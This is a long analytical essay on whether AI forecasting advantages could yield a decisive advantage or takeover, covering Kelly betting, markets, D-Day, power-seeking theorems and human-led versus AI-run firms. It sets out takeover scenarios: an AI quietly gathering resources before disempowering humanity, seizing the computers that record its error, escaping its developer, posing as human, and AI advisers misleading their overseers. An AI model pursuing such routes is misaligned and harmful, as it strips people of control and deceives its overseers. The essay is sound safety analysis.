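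Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that most planning is short-range thinking applied to long-range questions. If he is right, an AI that becomes much better at short-range thinking will also become better at strategy, even if it can't predict any further ahead. Christiano accepted that some skills, such as forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, may take longer to learn. His argument fits the ship, since a captain with better instruments and faster reactions will do better on a voyage of any length.

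Replanning also makes it harder to distinguish short-term from long-term AI. A commenter described an agent that writes a plan to maximize a company's long-term profit, carries out the first step, and then starts again. Developers could train each part on a short-term task, for example by having the agent imitate plans written by human experts. Yet the agent would act as if it were pursuing profit over decades. Edelman agreed that this might be an interesting middle ground, although he thought it was closer to a long-term AI.

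Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes replanning central to his case for worrying about AI. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he argues that achieving difficult things in a complicated world depends in large part on the ability to keep turning back towards a target. On this view, persistence is more valuable when the world is unpredictable. He writes that the more an AI's success depends on revising its plans when something unexpected happens, the more consistently it will steer the world towards particular outcomes.

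But the ship's captain has an unusually easy problem. The captain can tell from the distance to the port whether the ship is making progress, and can correct a mistake the next day. Many strategic decisions lack one or both of these features.

An agent that replans often still needs a way to measure progress. A chess program replans after every move and usually looks only a limited number of moves ahead, so it has to score the positions it reaches by estimating who will eventually win. If those estimates are bad, the program will work efficiently towards losing positions. Similarly, a company that replans every week still has to decide whether a larger market share is worth a lower profit, and it may not find out for years whether it was right.

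An agent that replans therefore needs to judge which situations are promising instead of predicting events. A superintelligence could be much better at this than people, but nobody has shown that it would be. AI has so far done poorly on *TASTE*, the test of judging research proposals.

Some decisions can't be corrected. A government can't undo starting a war, and a company that sells its main factory may never get it back. An agent making such a decision has to rely on whatever forecast it has. A cautious agent could avoid many irreversible decisions, but an agent that wants to take power from everyone else would eventually have to make at least one.

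### Resources that help in almost any future

An agent that can't tell what will happen can still prepare by gathering money, allies and computing power. Suppose ten technologies are equally likely to become an industry's standard, and backing the right one is worth $100 million. A company that commits to one now makes $10 million on average. If it keeps its cash, waits until the winner is clear and pays an extra $40 million to catch up, it makes $60 million. It does better without predicting anything, as long as it has the cash and can still enter late.

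Mathematicians have proved a related result about goals. In a simple example, an agent can either shut itself down or enter a hall with three doors, each leading to a different ending. If each of the four endings, including shutdown, is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, entering the hall is the best choice three times out of four. With 99 doors, it would be the best choice 99% of the time.

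Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a position as how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of all the options another action leads to. For any goal, consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the possible states of the world. The action with more options is at least as good as the other for at least half of these shuffled goals.

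The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, an agent that always sees the current state, and goals that depend only on which states occur. It also assumes that the agent knows the probability of every consequence of its actions and always chooses the best action. Such an agent predicts as well as anyone could, so the theorem shows only that a perfect planner would often want to keep its options open, not that an agent with poor foresight would succeed by gathering power.

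Turner has since argued that perfect planners are a poor guide to the systems that training produces. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so the theorem's claim about "most goals" isn't a claim about most AI systems. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow agreed that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to prefer options that leave it more choices later. But he found no general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to fears of catastrophe.

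The theorem also treats other people as part of a fixed environment, but in practice they react. If a country doubles its army, its neighbours may arm themselves or form an alliance, and the country may end up with less power than before. An agent that gathers resources has to predict such reactions, or at least notice them early and adjust.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that an AI that knows the future is unpredictable might not follow any particular plan for taking over. It could collect resources and power, which wouldn't necessarily alarm anyone, because ordinary companies do the same. Once it had enough, it could disempower humanity in a single decisive move. The commenter thought this might work even if the AI were worse than humans at long-term planning.

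The commenter added that an AI might do this without having intended it from the start. A system that wants only to lower its recorded error on the current task has no reason to prepare a takeover whose benefits would come much later. But if it happened to have enough power to seize the computers that keep the record, it might do so immediately.

Edelman asked why an AI without superhuman long-term planning would be more likely to dominate the world than people who also want to and have short-term AI to help them, since those people could accumulate resources in the same way. The commenter agreed that such people might plausibly take over the world, but called this misuse of AI rather than a failure to align it. Edelman replied that the same defences, including cooperation among the other parties and the threat of mutual destruction, could work against both, as long as the AI was not significantly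 more capable than its human-run opponents.

His reply is a good answer to the claim that flexible resources favour AI in particular, because money is as useful to a person as to a machine. But the reply now depends on people having tools and resources comparable to the AI's, rather than on the future being unpredictable. It also implies that somebody could gain dangerous power without planning far ahead.

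### Winning by engineering

The long takeover plan that Barak and Edelman imagine, with its companies, election campaigns and secret laboratories, could fail at many points. If it has 100 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure ends the plan, it will work only about 0.6% of the time. A three-step plan would work about half the time even if each step had only an 80% chance of success. An AI that understood how unpredictable the world is would therefore look for a short plan.

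Engineering has sometimes decided a contest quickly. At the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 of its opponents in a morning and lost about 50 men. Its commanders didn't have to foresee the next decade of Sudanese politics to win. But the quick victory depended on a campaign of more than two years, during which they built a railway across the desert to supply the army.

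Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim for technical superiority in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will have goals that nobody intended and will kill everyone in pursuing them. They don't claim to know how it would win. They compare the conflict to a chess game against a much stronger program, where anyone can predict the winner without being able to predict the program's moves. They also expect a superintelligence to use technology that people don't understand, just as European guns were unfamiliar to the Aztecs.

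The chess comparison is a fair answer to the objection that we can't forecast a defeat without forecasting the moves. Physicists often predict the outcome of a process without following its details. But people trust the prediction about chess because they have seen programs win thousands of games under the same rules. No similar record exists for a superintelligence acting in the world, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show separately that its advantage would be just as large there.

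The clearest evidence of such skill comes from hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. However, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Barak and Edelman expected AI to become very good at hacking, so their argument doesn't depend on AI being bad at it.

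Breaking into computers falls far short of a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals. An AI that disabled a country's power grid might cut off its own electricity. To keep what it had won, it would need people or robots to run power stations, repair machines and make new chips. Even in the fictional takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the AI goes through several stages. It escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. It relies on a mixture of replanning, gathering resources and engineering, and no single step is enough to win.

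An attack is also only partly an engineering task. An AI could test its software on a copy of the target's systems, but it couldn't test how several governments would react to a real attack. It might get only one attempt, because a failed attack would warn everyone. The decision to attack would therefore remain strategic, however good the weapons were.

But the reactions that mattered most would come within hours, days or weeks. That may well fall inside Barak and Edelman's sweet spot, the range where an AI's forecasts might be much better than those of unaided people. An AI that prepared flexibly for years and then tried to win in a fortnight would need its best forecasts in that range. Barak and Edelman would then have to rely on their other claim, that the defenders would have AI help too.

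## When does a small edge in prediction decide a market or a war?

In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay on LessWrong, the commenter who brought up the lifespan of the sun objected that a strategist often needs to be only "one step ahead" of an adversary to win the whole prize. For example, an army that could predict the weather one day further ahead might gain a major advantage, and a trader with better price forecasts could "make a killing in finance".

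The two-forecaster model shows how long one side's forecasts can stay useful after the other's fail, but not how much that extra time is worth, which depends on the contest. A trader can use a slight advantage thousands of times, while a general planning an invasion may get to use it once.

### How a small edge grows

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, calculated how fast a gambler can get rich by knowing slightly more than everyone else. His gambler gets tips on baseball games between evenly matched teams over a private wire, and he can still bet at even money. The wire is noisy, so some tips are wrong.

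Let p be the chance that a tip is right, and let f be the fraction of current wealth that the gambler stakes each time. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the share of wins approaches p, so the logarithm of wealth grows on average by this much per bet:

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest where its derivative with respect to f is zero. There p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so the best stake is f = 2p − 1. That is a tenth of wealth for someone who is right 55% of the time, and a fiftieth for someone who is right 51% of the time. Kelly's main result was that the best growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information.

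| Chance of being right | Stake | Typical growth after 20 bets | Typical growth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1.1-fold | 150-fold |
| 51% | 2% | 1.004-fold | 1.2-fold |

For small advantages, g is about f²/2, so the wealth of a gambler with a fifth of the advantage grows about a twenty-fifth as fast. Luck also matters much more in a short series. The gambler who is right 55% of the time is ahead about 59% of the time after 20 bets and about 94% of the time after 1,000.

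A trading program can make 1,000 bets in a morning. A company that makes four major strategic decisions a year would need five years to make 20 and 250 years to make 1,000. Kelly's formula therefore supports the commenter's point about finance, but it gives Barak and Edelman a new reason to think that a slightly better forecaster would gain little as a chief executive.

Repeating a bet also doesn't make a small edge compound unless the winnings can be reinvested. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. If he won 55% of his even-money bets, he would make about $100 from 1,000 of them, because his gains would add up instead of multiplying. A company can reinvest its profits, but predicting one crisis correctly does not double the territory a government has going into the next.

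### The danger of large bets

The commenter also argued that a slight advantage could be decisive because a forecaster can bet large sums or borrow heavily to bet. Kelly's formula shows why this is dangerous. If the gambler who is right 55% of the time stakes 20% instead of 10%, the growth rate falls slightly below zero. A gambler who wrongly believed that the tips were right 60% of the time would stake 20%, so overestimating their accuracy by five percentage points is enough to lose the whole benefit of the tips.

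Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, is the standard example. At the start of 1998 it had borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of its own. It lost over $4 billion that year when its bets failed at the same time, and a group of banks had to rescue it.

Large bets can still make sense for an agent that doesn't mind ruin. Kelly accepts that if the game will stop after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. An AI that cared only about taking over the world might stake everything on a 55% chance if it expected no better opportunity. But it would still have a 45% chance of failing, so its small advantage would hardly decide the outcome.

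### What limits the compounding

The 150-fold growth in the table assumes that other people keep offering even money, but in practice they notice that they are losing. Kelly points out that extra betting on the likely winner brings down odds that are too generous, and he thought the stock market probably works the same way. When a trader acts on information, the price changes and reveals some of that information to everyone.

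This happens faster the more the trader buys. As a rule of thumb, an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. For a share whose price typically changes by 2% a day, buying 1% of the day's trading volume raises the price by about 0.2%, while buying 25% raises it by about 1%. If a forecaster correctly expects a rise of 0.5%, the small order makes money, but the large one leaves no profit because it raises the price by more than the expected gain.

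Fees can eliminate a small advantage. Suppose a winning one-dollar bet returns $1.96 instead of $2. A bettor who is right 51% of the time gets back slightly less than a dollar on average and should stop betting, while one who is right 55% of the time still makes an average of nearly eight cents per bet.

Rivals also learn. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 company characteristics that academics had found to predict share returns. The extra returns were 26% lower after the original samples ended, and 58% lower after the research was published. McLean and Pontiff attribute the first drop largely to the original researchers mistaking some luck for a pattern, and the further drop to investors trading on the research.

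### Quantitative funds and AI traders

The Medallion fund, which the American firm Renaissance Technologies runs with computer models, is the strongest evidence that a tiny advantage can pay. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the fund's average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% before fees. Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades, which was enough because it made so many.

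Medallion also shows a limit to compounding. Growing at 66% a year, $10 billion would exceed the value of all the world's listed shares within 20 years. Renaissance instead keeps the fund at around $10 billion and pays out the profits, because larger trades would move prices too much. Its partners have become billionaires without gaining control of the market.

The same firm has done much less well at longer horizons. Its funds for outside investors hold shares for longer than Medallion does, and in 2020 the largest of them lost about a fifth while Medallion gained about 76%. The gap is normally smaller, because 2020 was an unusually bad year for the outside funds. Still, Barak and Edelman would expect such a gap from forecasters whose advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens.

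Medallion is also an exception among funds run by computer. Campbell Harvey and colleagues (2017) compared thousands of hedge funds and found that, after adjusting for risk, those following fixed rules did about as well as those where people chose the investments. Three of the four researchers worked for Man Group, which runs funds of both kinds.

Research by Ed deHaan and colleagues (2025) suggests that ordinary fund managers leave a lot of public information unused. They trained an AI model on data from before 1990 and let it adjust the holdings of American mutual funds every quarter until 2020. It would have beaten 93% of the managers over that period. However, the model traded against people who lacked its methods and computing power, which nobody had in 1990. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink if many investors use such models.

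Language models have a weaker record as traders. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained 5%, but the other four lost between 31% and 63%. The ranking is weak evidence of skill because the trial was so short and the assets were so volatile. The losses are more informative, because a trader who couldn't predict prices at all could have avoided most of them by making smaller bets.

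Longer tests give similar reasons for caution. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several published language-model trading strategies on up to 20 years of data from more than 100 shares. Most of the reported advantages disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and too bold when it fell. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which ran 21 models on live prices for 50 days, found that the models people rated highest in conversation were not reliably better at trading.

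Developers have released much more capable models since those tests. If one of them gave its owner a reliable advantage, the owner would have good reason to keep quiet, so the best AI traders may be better than those in public contests. But the advantage would shrink as others obtained similar models. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang, who showed in 2023 that ChatGPT could predict share returns from news headlines, later reported that the profits fell as more investors adopted language models.

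### The forecast for Normandy

War gives fewer chances to use a predictive edge than trading does, but a single forecast can matter far more. The Allied invasion of Normandy needed a low tide soon after dawn, moonlight for the airborne troops and reasonably calm weather. In early June 1944, only the 5th, 6th and 7th had the right tide and moonlight, and the next chance would come about two weeks later.

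General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, had chosen 5 June for the Normandy landings. Early on 4 June he postponed them because his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, expected a storm. That evening Stagg told him that the weather would improve briefly, starting the next day. Eisenhower provisionally decided to go on 6 June and confirmed the order early on the 5th.

German forecasters expected the bad weather to continue. Erwin Rommel, who commanded the forces defending the coast, had gone home to Germany for his wife's birthday, and several other commanders were on their way to a war game in Rennes. The invasion took them by surprise.

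The Allies' advantage came mainly from their observations. Weather in that region usually arrives from the west, and the Allies had reports from Ireland, Iceland, ships and aircraft, while Germany had lost most of its Atlantic sources. In the horizon formula, the Allies had a smaller initial error. A more intelligent German meteorologist with the same observations might still have missed the break in the storm.

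The forecast was also far from certain. Stagg had to combine the views of three teams that often disagreed, and the weather on the day was barely good enough. If Eisenhower had waited for the next suitable tides, he might have sent his troops into the storm that struck the Channel on 19 June and wrecked one of the Allies' two artificial harbours.

The D-Day forecast supports the commenter's example of an army that can see one day further ahead. But the forecast was valuable because the Allies had about 150,000 men ready to land, control of the air and a deception plan that kept many German troops near Calais. Germany was also losing in the east, so a failed landing might well have prolonged the war without changing who won.

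### Foreknowledge without victory

On Crete three years earlier, the side with better information lost. Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the Allied troops there, knew from decoded German messages that paratroops would attack around 20 May 1941 and which airfields they wanted. The Germans came as expected, and the defenders killed a large share of the first wave.

Freyberg had more men on the island than Germany sent, but he had little artillery, few working radios and almost no aircraft. On the first night, the commander defending the airfield at Maleme lost contact with some of his companies, believed they were gone and withdrew. German planes then brought in reinforcements, and the Allies had to evacuate Crete by the end of the month.

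In *Intelligence in War* (2003), the military historian John Keegan called his chapter on the battle of Crete "Foreknowledge No Help". That goes slightly too far, since German losses were so heavy that Hitler gave up large airborne attacks. Historians also disagree about whether Freyberg misread the messages and worried too much about a sea landing. But even with a perfect forecast of the attack, he would still have lacked fighter planes. The decision that lost the airfield also depended on what was happening a mile away that evening, which could not have been learned from decoded messages.

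### Does better prediction make human judgement more important?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognizing a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. They use "judgement" to mean deciding what is worth achieving and what to give up for it.

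They argue that cheaper prediction makes the other parts of a decision more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. An army with a hundred times as many predictions needs more good data to base them on, and more people to decide what to do about them. How much of a task a machine can take over then depends on the data and on how clearly people can state the goal:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
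|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in choosing targets |
| **Goals that are hard to specify** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Opponents will also adapt. If AI becomes good at solving a military problem, Goldfarb and Lindsay write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The adversary might feed the AI false data, spread disinformation, or try to divide an alliance instead of fighting its army. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars involving AI to be longer and less decisive. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), a fuller version of the argument, predicts much uncertainty, friction within military organizations and constant controversy.

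One reply is that officers will not be able to keep prediction and judgement separate. Johnson (2022) expects the line between machines that analyse data and people who make decisions to blur increasingly. If software considers thirty plans and shows a commander the best three, that selection already depends on many judgements about acceptable risks and losses. A commander with only a minute to choose can do little more than accept the software's ranking. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an American article from autumn 2025, still describes human judgement as indispensable, but warns officers against blind dependence on AI output.

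A more serious difficulty is that Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgement narrowly, as deciding what to value. Their argument is about armies that use AI as a tool, where people have to decide what the army is fighting for because the army is theirs. An AI with its own long-term goals would not need people to supply them, so the argument gives no reason to think it would lack judgement in this sense.

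Goldfarb and Lindsay's essay also describes the AI of 2020, which they treated as statistical prediction rather than a step towards general intelligence. Language models can now interpret a vague order and ask what the commander meant, which used to require a person. A complement to prediction gains value only until machines can supply it too. For some years, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but this is no longer true. Chess, however, has a clear goal and perfect data, the conditions under which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to win.

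Two parts of their argument would still apply to a superintelligence. Wars provide little data on the questions that matter most, such as when a government will surrender, and opponents can deliberately make old data useless. But a superintelligence could do the same to its opponents, and might be better at it than they are.

### AI in war games and planning

Recent experiments show how AI behaves in simulated crises, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would win a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each turn, every model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

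In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one intended for the battlefield). No model ever surrendered. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements while the stakes were low, which made it look trustworthy, but went beyond them once the conflict became serious. GPT-5.2 was restrained and usually lost in games with no fixed end, but when the last turn was known in advance, it escalated sharply and won most of its games.

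These models could evidently reason about what a rival believed and exploit it, which is close to what the commenter meant by being one step ahead. But the models played only 21 games, all against each other. A strategy that wins such a game might fail against a person, and real leaders must live with the consequences of a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour also shows how much the results depend on the rules.

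An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national-security experts with language models that simulated players in the same crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices but differed considerably on particular actions. The experiment measured how closely the models' choices matched the experts', so it could not show which group had chosen better.

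A 2025 test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has the same limitation. The center asked seven models what countries should do in 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and several were more willing to recommend it to the United States or Britain than to China or Russia. The test didn't measure whether the models could predict the results of using force.

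AI has shown a clearer advantage in detailed planning. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which officers and software proposed responses to problems such as a sudden change of target. In one experiment, the officers took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster. Reviewers judged 48% of the officers' plans workable, compared with 97% of the best program's. A general involved said that in an earlier round the software had been fast, but some of its plans would not have worked.

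Matching available aircraft and weapons to targets is mostly an engineering task, because a reviewer can quickly check whether a plane has enough fuel and the right bombs. Barak and Edelman would expect AI to excel at it. Many such decisions in one campaign could add up to a large advantage, even if the software could not predict how the war would end.

No result here isolates the value of prediction. Researchers could run the same war game several hundred times, giving one side more accurate forecasts of its opponent's moves and keeping everything else the same. They could then measure how often the better-informed side won, and whether it kept its advantage when the opponent knew about the forecasts and tried to make them wrong.

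### Could AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive advantage as one large enough to allow complete world domination. He thought the leading AI project would probably gain one if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, because no rival could catch up in time. If the change took years, he thought several projects would probably stay close together.

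Even a very large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. But it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and it never seriously tried to use its monopoly to rule the world. That may reflect the choices of a war-weary democracy as much as the limits of its power, so it is weak evidence about an AI that wanted to rule.

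Today a country would also have to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to let a country do this soon. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos almost simultaneously, and stop any weapons that survived. It could never rehearse the whole attack under real conditions.

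An advantage in prediction that would be enormous in a market would be too small to disarm a country that keeps missile submarines at sea. Suppose the country has ten at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The attacker will find all ten only about 60% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, it will miss at least one about 10% of the time, and a single submarine can destroy many cities.

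AI can also help the side that is hiding. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, argues that AI could make it easier to deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts. Cheap decoys that are hard to tell from a submarine make the submarine harder to find, even if the searcher's software improves.

But an attacker might not need to find the submarines. It could try to break into the systems that transmit their orders, or persuade the people in charge not to fire. Deterrence also works only against an opponent that has something to lose and knows who could defeat it. A hostile AI that depended on power stations and chip factories would have a lot to lose, but its victims might not realize in time that they were under attack, or who was attacking them.

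Economic growth is a slower route. In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If AI and robots do most of the work, a country can invest its output in building more of them. If two economies start equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 20%, the first will be 2.2 times as large as the second after ten years and 11 times as large after thirty. Davidson argues that if growth also accelerates, a leader could end up with nearly all of the world's output.

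Other countries would have time to respond to that. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the rival's project, with cyberattacks or by bombing its data centres. It is hard to predict whether the state would notice early enough, and whether it would risk a war to stop the rival.

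In all of these analyses, a decisive advantage comes mainly from finding submarines, breaking into computers or building factories faster than anyone else, which are largely engineering tasks, rather than from forecasting. Better forecasts would help the leading side choose when to act, but they could not replace its technical lead.

### Conditions for a decisive edge

The commenter's intuition about taking the whole prize is right for contests that repeat until one side owns everything, because repetition can turn a small advantage into near-certain victory. Imagine two companies that each hold ten regional markets. The loser of each round gives the winner one market, until one company has all twenty. If the better forecaster wins 55% of the rounds, it takes everything about 88% of the time. Even if it starts with ten markets and its rival has thirty, it wins about 87% of the time, compared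 with 25% if the two were equally able.

But the outcome also depends on the number of rounds. The contest between equal companies lasts about 76 rounds on average, or 19 years at four rounds a year. A weaker forecaster that understood this would try to settle everything in one round, which it would have a 45% chance of winning. Goldfarb and Lindsay's savvy adversary could change the problem in this way, for example by starting a price war that only one company could survive. If the better forecaster had a 51% chance of winning each round instead of 55%, it would win the equal contest only about 60% of the time, however long it lasted.

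Speed can matter more than accuracy when the first to act gets the whole prize. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied races between high-speed traders on the London Stock Exchange. When news makes a price out of date, the fastest trader profits and the others get nothing. The average race lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and six firms won more than 80% of them. They estimate that these races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

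The value of this speed depends on the rules. Budish has proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together at short, fixed intervals. Traders would then compete on price, and being a few millionths of a second faster would no longer help. Nobody can impose such a rule in a war, but armies still have to move fuel and troops, so a plan that an AI chose in a second might take weeks to carry out.

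An edge also lasts only as long as rivals lack the same tools. If Germany had received the Allies' weather reports in June 1944, its forecasters might have seen the same break in the storm. Commenting on hacking, Barak similarly expected attackers and defenders both to use AI to search for software flaws, which would make both more capable without necessarily giving either an advantage.

The leader's gain in the meantime depends on how often it can use its advantage. Someone who is right 55% of the time needs about 140 of Kelly's bets to double their wealth. If rivals take six months to catch up, a trading program has ample time to make that many bets, while a chief executive who makes four major decisions a year will have made only two.

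## Would humans with AI tools keep up with an AI strategist?

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and AI runs the other entirely, including as chief executive. They expect the first firm to keep up, because both firms would have equally good engineering and a better long-range planner at the top would add little. They do not claim that people without AI tools could hold off a superintelligence.

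### Adviser or chief executive

In the first firm, the chief executive uses AI to simulate the effects of decisions and suggest options, but makes each decision and judges the results. The AI has to explain how a proposal would improve a figure people understand, such as revenue. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy instead. The individual steps might show no progress, and the firm would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every reply its opponent could make. The only full explanation may be a tree of moves too large for anyone to read, so the firm would have to trust the AI blindly.

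They doubt that such strategies would pay in a noisy world. Suppose a plan costs $5 million now and returns $20 million if rivals respond as predicted. It is worth trying if the chance of success is above 25%. If an AI predicts each response correctly 80% of the time, the plan is worth trying when it depends on six responses in a row, but not seven. At 95% accuracy, the limit is 27. The AI-run firm's gain would therefore depend on how well it can predict its rivals.

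The human-led firm could still pursue some of these plans. Companies often accept years of losses while their customer numbers grow, and Barak wrote in the comments that a business can sacrifice one measure for another as long as it makes some measurable progress. The firm would miss only the plans that look bad by every measure until late, and many of those are poor bets.

An adviser can also make its reasoning easier to follow. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists centuries to discover. Some checking is possible even in the chess example. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that a powerful program can convince a much weaker checker of which side will win a game of limited length, by answering a series of partly random questions. But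 the proof needs exact rules, which business does not have. An adviser can explain why it expects a rival to cut prices, but the chief executive can't check the prediction until the rival acts.

They also think people would trust the human-led firm more. Boards already disagree about how good their human chief executives are, so they are unlikely to follow an AI blindly. One commenter argued that if the two firms were equally capable, the human-led one would win because other people would be more willing to deal with it. Barak agreed that an AI leader would face prejudice and might have to be twice as good as a human to get the same position.

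Vanessa Kosoy replied that the AI might well be vastly better. It could also pose as a human, or recruit one as a front by offering money and status. Trust matters a great deal to a company that needs banks, customers and regulators to cooperate, but it protects people only while they know who is really in charge.

### Can one person run a firm of AIs?

One commenter estimated that an AI running Amazon could take in about 30 million times as much information as Jeff Bezos. The commenter concluded that somebody who knew in detail what every part of the company was doing would notice opportunities that no summary reveals, such as two divisions that could help each other.

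A human chief executive could get some of this benefit from advisers. If Bezos could read 1,000 pages a day, the AI could read about 30 billion. Four layers of AI advisers, each reducing a hundred pages to one, would cut that to 300 pages. Two advisers might each leave out half of a clue, but a short-term AI could search the raw data for these split clues, and a person could check each one it found. The estimate therefore shows that the human must leave nearly all the reading to others, which Barak and Edelman already accept.

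The commenter's next objection is harder to answer. If the human makes the strategic decisions from the advisers' reports, a central planner with even a hundred times the human's capacity would do better. If the advisers' analysis settles the strategy and the human just signs it, the firm has built a long-term AI out of short-term ones. The commenter concluded that neither arrangement would stop AI-run companies from outcompeting human-run ones.

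A third possibility is that the human could choose the goals and leave the rest to AI. Deciding that growth matters more than profit takes little reading, and Barak and Edelman think that great chief executives' intuition is often about such priorities. This would keep the firm competitive, but the human would no longer check the quality of its plans. If the AI advisers were wrong or dishonest about what would produce growth, the chief executive might find out only when the firm failed to grow.

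### Tools against agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made a more general argument against relying on advisers. Some people had proposed that developers build only "tool AI", which answers questions and leaves people to act. Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents, which act for themselves. Waiting for a person is slow and expensive, and in fields such as high-speed trading the delay makes the system useless. An agent can also become more capable, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more effort on.

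This argument is strong against a firm in which a person approves every action. If AI finishes a task in an hour and approval takes a day, the firm needs 25 hours for work that a rival without approvals does in one. If the person checks only after every hundred tasks, the firm needs 124 hours and the rival 100. But if AI becomes ten times faster, the same hundred tasks take the firm 34 hours and the rival only ten. As AI speeds up, checking takes up a larger share of the firm's time, so competition will push people to check less often.

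Gwern's argument is weaker against Barak and Edelman, whose short-term AI can already drive cars and execute trades. Such a system can choose its own experiments and still have no aim beyond the current task. Speed is a reason to let AI act, but not by itself a reason to give it goals that last for years.

### The precedent of chess

In chess, teams of humans and computers consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, as Barak and Edelman note. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, popularized such teams in 1998. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because a human partner would no longer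 help.

In teams of people and chess programs, the people stopped contributing within about twenty years, but a team that plays the program's moves does not lose to the program. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, almost every game now ends in a draw. People can therefore keep up with a far stronger player if they have equally good tools and let those tools make the decisions. Handing over the decisions is the second half of the commenter's dilemma.

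Chess is a bad guide to how soon this would happen in business, because a chess program can learn from millions of finished games, but it is a better guide to what would follow. If a human chief executive's changes to the AI advisers' plans made them worse on average, the firm's owners would want fewer changes. Whether people stayed in control would then depend on whether the advisers really served them, which depends on the goals AI systems acquire in training.

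### Can developers keep AI short-term?

Barak and Edelman make five further claims to show that people could have powerful AI without long-term goals. In Claim 2, they suggest that developers may be able to extract the useful short-term parts of a long-term system. They again cite chess, where some of AlphaZero's components inspired improvements to Stockfish, a program with many hand-written rules. Stockfish then overtook programs trained the way AlphaZero was.

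Paul Christiano did not think this example succeeded and saw no clear way to do it even in principle. Edelman, who comments on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that extracting short-term parts is more likely than not extremely hard.

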